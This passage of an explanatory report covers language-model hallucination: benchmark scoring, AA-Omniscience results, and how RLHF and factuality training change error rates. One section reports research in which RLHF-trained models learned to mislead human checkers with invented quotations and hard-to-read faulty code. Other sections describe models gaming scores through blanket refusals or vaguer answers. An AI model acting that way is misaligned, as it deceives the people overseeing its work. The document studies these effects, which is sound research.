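Scoring may also be only one of several causes of guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, but also attributes it to RLHF, which it says rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. This is a problem for the proposed remedy, because an instruction to answer only above 90% confidence is useful only if the model can tell when it is 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI data showing that, after pretraining, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its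 success rate, and they note that later training can weaken this match. Better scoring would give developers a reason to restore the match, but would not restore it by itself.

Sorting answers into correct, wrong and declined is also crude. A wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine, and an answer like "sometime in autumn" doesn't clearly belong in any of the groups. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error does, but that depends on the application and the users, so they settle for openly stated thresholds.

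Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a good hallucination test would work if the old benchmarks stay unchanged, because a model that honestly declines to answer would gain points on the new test but lose them on hundreds of others. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience puts part of the proposal into practice. The 6,000 questions in its first version covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and Artificial Analysis kept those that were hard for current models. One question is which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 court case, and the answer is Faulkner County. The instructions tell the model to be clear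 if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A grader model marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the reference answer is 24.8, for example, an answer of 25 is partially correct. The main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses one point, so by the formula above a model should expect to gain by answering when it is more than 50% confident. But the instructions don't mention the penalty or the threshold. A model that declines unless it is 80% sure has therefore followed them, yet it misses points it could expect to gain on questions where its confidence is between 50% and 80%.

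The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

At the launch in November 2025, three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. A program that declined every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this and suggests a later version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. That would raise the scores of models that answer often and lower the confidence threshold for answering to 33%.

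In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower even though they haven't got worse. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, scoring 46 on the new version and 43 on the old. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already reported that more robust grading had slightly raised results on several of its tests, including this one. A developer therefore shouldn't calculate a reduction from scores on different versions.

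The table shows some results from both versions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of these figures for each model, and the others are approximations calculated from its formulas. The column for attempted questions leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Version 1, November 2025* | | | | | |
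| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| *Version 1.1, October 2026* | | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, about a third of GPT-5's, because it declined most of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5.

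In the newer results, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of all the models, but it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, but its error rate over all questions was about 17 points lower. Carbon is the better choice if you consider a wrong answer more than about half as bad as a right one is good. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

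Models have clearly improved since the launch. The best net score in 2025 came from a model that got 36% right and 31% wrong. Carbon gets far more right and far fewer wrong, even though the test has lost its easiest questions, so it can't have improved just by declining more. Training on the published questions is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private, and the 86 models it tested on version 1.1 scored almost the same on the private questions as on the public ones.

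The test also counts towards the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, so developers have some reason to care about it. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but a program that declined every question would get the full 5%. The old model in the invented example, with 400 correct answers and a hallucination rate of 90%, would get only 4.5% from the two parts combined.

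### What a lower hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% to 38%, which means the model much more often declines questions it can't answer correctly. The number of errors removed depends on how its accuracy changed, as these invented figures show.

| | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions |
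|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 88% | 44% | 47% |
| After, with the same accuracy | 50% | 38% | 19% | 28% |
| After, with lower accuracy | 30% | 38% | 27% | 47% |

If accuracy held steady, wrong answers fell by 57% and the remaining answers became much more reliable. If accuracy dropped to 30%, wrong answers fell by 40%, but the remaining answers were as likely to be wrong as before. A customer therefore needs the accuracy figures as well to interpret the fall from 88% to 38%.

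In Artificial Analysis's final results for version 1, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, far below the next model's 12%. So it gave wrong answers to at most about 1% of the questions, a real achievement for a model that presumably knows few of the answers. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation: a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out how sure it is. But a program that can only print "I don't know" would score 0%, so the 1% alone is no reason to use the model.

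### The curve of error against coverage

A developer can't tell from a single test result whether a model has become better at recognising its own mistakes or just more cautious. To find out, the developer needs to measure the error rate at several levels of coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers.

To get these figures, the developer needs a confidence score for every answer. They rank the answers from most to least confident, keep those above some cut-off and calculate the error rate among them. Repeating this with different cut-offs gives a curve. The table shows the results for the old model in the first invented example.

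| Answers kept | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, of attempted questions | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 most confident | 20% | 180 | 20 | 10% | 160 |
| 400 most confident | 40% | 300 | 100 | 25% | 200 |
| 600 most confident | 60% | 350 | 250 | 42% | 100 |
| All 940 | 94% | 400 | 540 | 57% | −140 |

At 60% coverage, the old model gives 350 correct answers and 250 wrong ones, the same result the developer got from fine-tuning. The fine-tuning only moved the model along its existing curve, and the developer could have achieved the same with a cut-off on the old model. A real improvement would lower the curve, so that at 60% coverage 30% of the answers might be wrong instead of 42%.

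The shape of the curve depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores carry no information, the curve is flat, as with the coin toss, and declining more questions reduces coverage without lowering the error rate. If the scores separate the answers very well, declining a small share of questions removes most of the errors.

In the published SimpleQA results, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and got 76% of those answers wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% and got 54% of those wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini clearly did better than o4-mini would have done by declining at random. But the results give only one coverage level for each model, so they can't rule out that o4-mini would also have reached 54% if a confidence cut-off had removed the least confident half of its answers.

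Many deployers can't see a model's internal confidence, but they can state a confidence threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. They ask the same questions several times, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 50% confident, then 75%, then 90%, and record its coverage and error rate each time. If the model follows the instruction and its confidence is well calibrated, fewer than 10% of its answers should be wrong at the 90% threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration" and leave open whether existing models have it. If a model gives the same answers at every threshold, the deployer gets only one coverage figure and one error rate, and needs another way to decide which answers to withhold.

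## How ordinary fine-tuning and human feedback change error rates

Developers fine-tune models mainly to make them more useful, for example by teaching them to follow instructions or solve maths problems, but this training also changes how often the models state falsehoods. The best evidence comes from controlled comparisons of the same model before and after one kind of training. Comparing a product with its successor gives weaker evidence, because the two usually differ in size, training text and many other ways.

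### Early evidence that errors fell

GPT-3 could only continue a text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned it into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that carried out requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked the model's answers to supply the preferences for RLHF.

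The contractors also looked for made-up content in tasks where the model had to stick to a text in the prompt, such as summarizing. The rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, a relative reduction of 49%. Both models had the same pretraining, so the reduction came from fine-tuning. But summaries, answers from a supplied text and extraction accounted for only about 9% of the prompts, so this result is weak evidence about customers' other requests.

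Some of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 probably came from attempting the task at all. One prompt contained a news article about American unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend. GPT-3 continued the article and added a quotation from an economist that wasn't in the original. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points as requested, but one suggested that job gains had recently grown, when the article said they had slowed.

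Human feedback doesn't seem to have caused this drop in made-up content. A version of InstructGPT with only supervised fine-tuning made up content less often than the finished model, so the RLHF stage raised the rate again. The contractors still preferred the RLHF version's answers.

The gains were less clear on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest of their three models got slightly worse. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model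 never learned to reject false premises because few training prompts contained them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than the older GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF, but much higher afterwards. It no longer chose the saying "you can't teach an old dog new tricks" as an answer, for instance. OpenAI didn't check whether its RLHF data included TruthfulQA questions, so the model may have learned some of the answers directly. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average with and without RLHF. This suggests that RLHF made the model more likely to answer with facts instead of popular sayings, but didn't add to its knowledge.

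### How feedback can distort a model's confidence

After pretraining, GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence closely matched its accuracy. OpenAI found that post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, made its calibration much worse. The test used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

The mathematics of RLHF suggests one reason. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model to maximise, on average,

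reward − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability),

where the probabilities are those of an answer after and before RLHF, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the old model. (They also added a term to preserve what the model had learned in pretraining.) Without that extra term, the best the model can do is to make

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

Suppose the old model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A really is right 60% of the time. The reward model scores A higher than B by 2β because A sounds better. The odds on A are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The new model gives A a probability of 92%, but A is still right only 60% of the time. (These figures are invented, and OpenAI published too little about GPT-4's training to show that this is what happened.)

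Poor calibration can leave a model's answers, and so its error rate, unchanged, but it makes the errors harder to filter out. A developer who withholds answers below 90% confidence will now let through many that are only 60% likely to be correct. The developer therefore has to retest the cut-off after every round of fine-tuning.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning causes hallucinations when the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know. Suppose a contractor looks up the director of the Port Ellery museum and writes the correct name in an example answer. If the model has never seen the name, the example may teach it to produce names it doesn't know.

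Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short questions about facts from the public database Wikidata, such as the location of Benedict (Hubbard County). They had the model answer each question 170 times, with varied prompts, and classified the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining.

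| Facts in the training set | Correct on the test after a short training run | Correct after 50 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model always got them right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Model sometimes got them right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The short runs stopped when accuracy peaked on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes. By then the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The unknown facts had done little harm at that stage, but did more as the model memorised them. The copy trained only on unknown facts even lost facts that the original model had known reliably. Its accuracy on those fell from 96% after the short run to 56% after 50 passes.

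Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results from all the training sets:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore costs about as much accuracy as learning a known one gains. The harm from unknown facts also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training set, at a little over a third of the strength. Training on the locations of obscure places, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

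A developer can limit the errors that fine-tuning adds by stopping training early or by removing from the training data any facts the model didn't already know. But stopping early can lower human ratings of the model. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised model for 16 passes through the data because the extra training improved those ratings, even though validation loss showed overfitting after one pass.

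In the training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know" raised accuracy on attempted questions from 43.0% to 61.8%, and extra training no longer lowered it. But the model answered only 59% of the questions, so right answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, while wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%.

The experiment covered one model and very short answers, but other researchers have found similar effects. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study by Ren and colleagues (2024) that used multiple-choice questions, and the developers of the training method FLAME found the effect in longer text. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism from Sun and colleagues (2025), that a model that learns a new fact becomes more likely to produce the names in that fact even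 where they are irrelevant. Researchers were still looking for remedies in 2026, as the title of *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) indicates. Developers can already avoid part of the problem by matching their training examples to what a model learned in pretraining, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. When a model can't work out the answer in a training example, it can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer such examples have. It then gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question. If the unfamiliar examples all have specific names as answers, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions with a specific name.

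Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on trivia questions. The first copy learned the true answer to every question, and it gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for randomly chosen questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. So to teach a model to decline unfamiliar questions, the "I don't know" examples have to be on questions that particular model can't answer.

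In a multiple-choice version, the researchers made B or C the answer to every unfamiliar training question. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's guesses shifted towards B and C.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for "I don't know", the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When they deducted nothing for it, a guess raised the expected score only above 60% confidence, and the model declined to answer unfamiliar questions.

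Reward models can go wrong in the same way. When every unfamiliar answer in its training data was marked correct, a reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. Something similar could happen in RLHF if raters approve claims they can't check.

### Training on what people approve of

People sometimes approve wrong answers, so RLHF may teach a model to make its mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

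The researchers then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. For the reading questions they hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programs they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced each output.

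| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of answers to this kind of question | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row of the table, someone who checked 100 wrong answers would have missed about 41 before the training and about 65 after it, an increase of 59%. This change matters to a deployer whose staff check the model's work, but a benchmark with reliable reference answers wouldn't show it.

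After training, the models were better at making wrong answers look right. One supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of statistics, and the person judging it cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test tried by the students checking them.

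The judges spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its answers were actually correct, it became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

The effect could be larger or smaller in other settings. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the judges had little chance to check a quotation against the passage. The programming reward stood in for human feedback because the researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often today's much larger models mislead people in this way.

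### Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers

A developer can avoid the weaknesses of human raters by training a model on maths problems and having a program check the answers. But if "I don't know" never earns a reward, this training encourages guessing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of such training on how often models decline to answer. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions.

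The researchers made some of these questions by removing necessary information from ordinary problems. In one original problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version doesn't say that the numbers start at 1, so it can't be solved. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

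After the standard training, the four models declined to answer between 0% and 16% of the unanswerable questions, although the researchers had told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. All four had declined more often before the training. The problem also affected questions that weren't about maths, such as where all aliens are located.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining those. Three of the four models then declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still answered nearly all the unanswerable maths problems. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell, mostly by 0 to 5 percentage points, but by 7 to 10 points for three of the models on a set of 40 competition problems.

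These results don't show whether training also made the models decline factual questions that have answers. One model declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but the tests included no answerable ones. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. To rule this out, a developer would also need to measure how many answerable factual questions the model declines.

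### Comparing one product with the next

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI says the model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's own factuality tests, which it had designed to be difficult. Both models had been through RLHF, and GPT-4 also came from a different pretraining run, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, though it is useful to a customer choosing between the two.

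The same caution applies when a newer product does worse. In its 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people. This comparison doesn't establish that training models to reason makes them less truthful, as many readers concluded, because o1 was also a reasoning model, and o4-mini is smaller and probably knows fewer facts.

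OpenAI says o3 produces more right claims and more wrong ones because it makes more claims overall. If the rates are shares of all questions, this could account for the doubling, but unless o1 declined more than half of the questions, o3's answers must also have been less reliable on average. That could happen even if o3 knew as much as o1, because the extra questions it attempted were probably the ones o1 was least sure about.

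Reasoning can also reduce errors. Calderon and colleagues found that it helped models recall many facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly. Reasoning models also don't have to guess as often as o4-mini did. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer far more of the SimpleQA questions.

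## How to train a model for factual accuracy

Ordinary human feedback rewards answers that people like, and rewarding correct maths answers encourages guessing. A developer who wants fewer false statements can instead train the model on a signal that depends on whether its claims are true. The simplest methods need only a set of questions with known answers. Training on long answers also requires a way to check many claims at once, and the most demanding methods check new answers throughout training.

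### Examples of "I don't know"

R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is a form of supervised fine-tuning. The developer finds the training questions the model can't answer, changes their target answers to "I don't know", and trains on the whole set. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed refusals showed why the first step matters.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their method with a version of R-Tuning in which the model answered each training question 256 times and a question counted as unknown only if every answer was wrong. This test of knowledge is lenient. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts, so this version would probably still train the model to answer it.

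R-Tuning was tested on four question sets: CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Without search, Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 53% of questions wrong and 32% right on average. After R-Tuning, it answered 34% wrong and 20% right. Its error rate on attempted questions stayed at about 62%, so on average it did no better than a model that declined questions at random. Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B did learn to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong. Its error rate on attempted questions fell from 73% to 54%, but its right answers fell from 23% of all questions to 10%.

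*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) got a better result from R-Tuning with Llama, training and testing on Natural Questions. Of the questions the model attempted, the share it got wrong fell from 59% to 43%. However, the share of all questions it answered correctly also fell, from 39% to 25%. R-Tuning is easy to carry out, but in both studies it reduced the number of right answers by more than a third.

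### Preference pairs without human raters

A long answer can be partly right, so replacing it with "I don't know" is seldom best. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) instead had a model write several answers to the same prompt and trained it to prefer the more accurate ones. They automated the checking because human checking would have been expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $2,000 to have people check 505 biographies, and at that price, checking the 2,880 biographies in Tian and colleagues' training set would have cost about $11,000.

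A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 288 people, and GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims. In one version of the method, a smaller model checked the claims against the person's Wikipedia article and scored the biography as in FActScore.

The other version needs no reference text, because it uses the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question has to be specific, since "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might also get the answer "basketball". The model itself then answers the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If the model is asked for a birth year and answers 1955 14 times and 1953 six times, the score is 0.7. Tian and colleagues also tried the sum of the squared shares, here 0.7²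 + 0.3² = 0.58. This is the chance that an answer picked at random is right, if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Both scores are also high when the model repeats the same misconception every time.

After scoring the answers, the developer pairs each one with every other answer to the same prompt and marks the higher-scoring one as better. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so 288 people yield almost 13,000 pairs, minus any ties.

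DPO then trains the model on the pairs. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) ÷ π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) ÷ π₀(y₂|x)]).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the better answer and y₂ the worse one. π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss is lower when the better answer's probability has grown more, relative to its starting value, than the worse answer's.

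At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, with β at 0.1. The number inside σ is then 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. (These figures are invented.)

The formula comes from the earlier result for RLHF that new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β). Solving this for the reward gives β × log(new probability ÷ old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels out when two answers are compared. DPO therefore doesn't need a separate reward model.

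DPO treats each answer as a whole, so if the better biography has 18 true claims and two false ones, training makes the false ones more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a later variant that uses a grader to mark factual errors in finer detail, and compares it with Tian and colleagues' method.

### Why the published reductions differ

Tian and colleagues first presented the method at a 2023 workshop, where they reported error reductions of "over 50%" for biographies and 20–30% for medical questions. They reported 58% and 40% in the abstract of their 2023 preprint, and 53% and 50% in the version for the 2024 ICLR conference. The preprint and conference figures compare Llama 2 after factuality training with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chatbot version of the same model.

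| | 2023 preprint | 2024 conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Biographies:** people in the test | 59 | 125 |
| Claims not rated correct, Llama-2-Chat | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| Claims not rated correct, factuality training | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Relative reduction, calculated from these rates | 58% | 47% |
| Reduction in the abstract | 58% | 53% |
| **Medical questions:** conditions in the test | 50 | 100 |
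| Claims not rated correct, Llama-2-Chat | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Claims not rated correct, factuality training | 21.7% | 19.1% |
| Relative reduction, calculated from these rates | 40% | 50% |
| Reduction in the abstract | 40% | 50% |

Between the two versions, the researchers roughly doubled the test sets and reran the experiments. The measured rates moved by one to three percentage points, which changed one relative reduction from 58% to 47% and the other from 40% to 50%. The 53% in the conference abstract looks like a mistake, because 12.0 divided by 22.6 gives 53%, the share of errors that remained, so the reduction was 47%. The workshop's ranges also appear in the preprint's introduction, although the preprint's own results for medical questions are a 21% reduction for Llama 1 and 40% for Llama 2.

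A developer who already has a chatbot should expect a smaller reduction than any of these figures. Tian and colleagues had trained their model only on the kind of answer in the test, whereas Meta had trained Llama-2-Chat for conversation in general. When Tian and colleagues applied their method to Llama-2-Chat itself, the error rate fell from 22.6% to 17.9% for biographies (a 21% reduction) and from 38.1% to 33.3% for medical answers (a 13% reduction).

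FActScore may also have overstated the improvement, because Tian and colleagues used it both to choose the better answers in training and to grade the final test. They therefore had people check 25 answers from each Llama 1 model. These checks confirmed the improvement but found it somewhat smaller than FActScore had indicated. For biographies, the error rate fell from 42% to 15% in the human checks, a reduction of 63%, and from 33% to 8% by FActScore, a reduction of 76%. For medical answers, the reduction was 52% in the human checks and 58% by FActScore.

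### Shorter and vaguer answers

Training on the share of correct claims can lead a model to say less. These are the conference results for Llama 1 on biographies, where the starting point is a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 70% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 14.5 | 3.7 | 81% |
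| Pairs scored by the model's confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 82% |

The last two models are equally accurate by FActScore. But confidence scoring removed almost four correct claims per biography, while Wikipedia scoring added one. This makes sense, because the confidence score depends on the model's confidence about a question and hardly at all on how much information the answer contains. A model can raise the score just by leaving out dates and other details for which its confidence is low.

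Training can also replace specific claims with vague ones. In a sample biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig, the supervised model wrote that she became interested in film in 2002 at the San Francisco Art Institute. After training with Wikipedia scores, the model instead wrote that she "started acting at a young age", which is hard to get wrong. The new biography also names *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice, and still credits Gerwig with a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but didn't appear in. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent than the supervised one in only 33 of 100 comparisons.

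Some users would accept a shorter answer if it were more reliable. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model that lets users choose how accurate its answers should be. The researchers generated training answers about 500 subjects at different levels of accuracy and put the target level in the prompt. Users can then ask the trained model to make fewer claims, each more likely to be correct.

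### Why more accurate examples can backfire

Answers written with search contain fewer errors, but training on them can produce a less accurate model than training on answers written without search. *FLAME* (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B. The pretrained model wrote biographies with and without retrieved documents, and those written with documents scored higher on FActScore. However, the model trained on these biographies then wrote less accurate biographies than the model trained on those written without documents.

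DPO also made the model fabricate more when the better answers were biographies written with retrieval and the worse ones were biographies written without it. Accuracy improved when the model wrote both answers in each pair without retrieval, and the one with the higher FActScore was used as the better answer.

*FLAME* concludes that training on new or unfamiliar knowledge encourages hallucination, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' results with short questions. Biographies written with retrieval, for example, can contain facts the model never learned. Tian and colleagues' method works partly because the model itself writes both answers in each pair, so training shifts it towards its own better answers.

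### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

DPO uses a fixed set of answers from the old model, which may stop resembling the model's current answers as training changes the model. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a grader gives each a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

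Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used GRPO with a reward of 1 if a grader found nothing in the answer that contradicted the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They took prompts from real conversations with chatbots, kept those that called for checkable facts, and stored up to ten web pages for each. The grader during training was a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which received each answer together with the most relevant passages.

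Chen and colleagues give an answer a score of zero if it contains any false claim. They wanted to avoid partial credit because small changes of style can raise a score based on the share of correct claims. An answer with 19 true claims and one false one would score 0.95 with partial credit, but scores zero under their rule. The rule could still encourage short answers. If each claim is independently true 95% of the time, a five-claim answer is free of errors 77% of the time, but a 20-claim answer only 36% of the time.

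"I don't know" also earns a reward of 1, because it contradicts nothing. A model trained only to maximize the reward would decline every question. The penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this. Because a right answer and "I don't know" earn the same reward, the reward doesn't shift their relative odds, and training mainly lowers the probability of wrong answers.

The grader checks only for contradictions, so if the model invents a museum director and none of the stored pages mentions the real one, the answer still earns the full reward. The stricter final tests counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it.

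For Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues report a 39.3% reduction in the share of incorrect claims in long answers. The model started at 61.9%, so it must have ended at about 37.6%. Their introduction instead gives a drop from 76.2% to 45.8%, perhaps for only one of the two test sets. In that comparison, DPO reached 66.9%, and a reward based on VeriScore's partial credit reached 51.7%. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so the reduction did not come simply from ending answers early.

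On short questions from two test sets, PopQA and GPQA, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% of all questions, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. This is a relative reduction of about 54%. The abstract reports 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA. Those figures are probably percentage points, because their average, 33, matches the fall from 60.6 to 27.6.

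Training with the all-or-nothing reward also largely preserved general skills. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows everyday instructions, the score fell by 1.4% with that reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore's. However, Chen and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general skills, so they partly selected for this result. A deployer that relies on another skill, such as translation, would have to test it separately.

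### Rewarding the decision to decline

For short questions with known answers, the developer can reward declining more than a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

With GRPO, giving "I don't know" a reward of 0 rather than −1 matters most on questions the model can't answer. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If both earn −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" earns 0, which is above average, so it becomes more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer earns the most.

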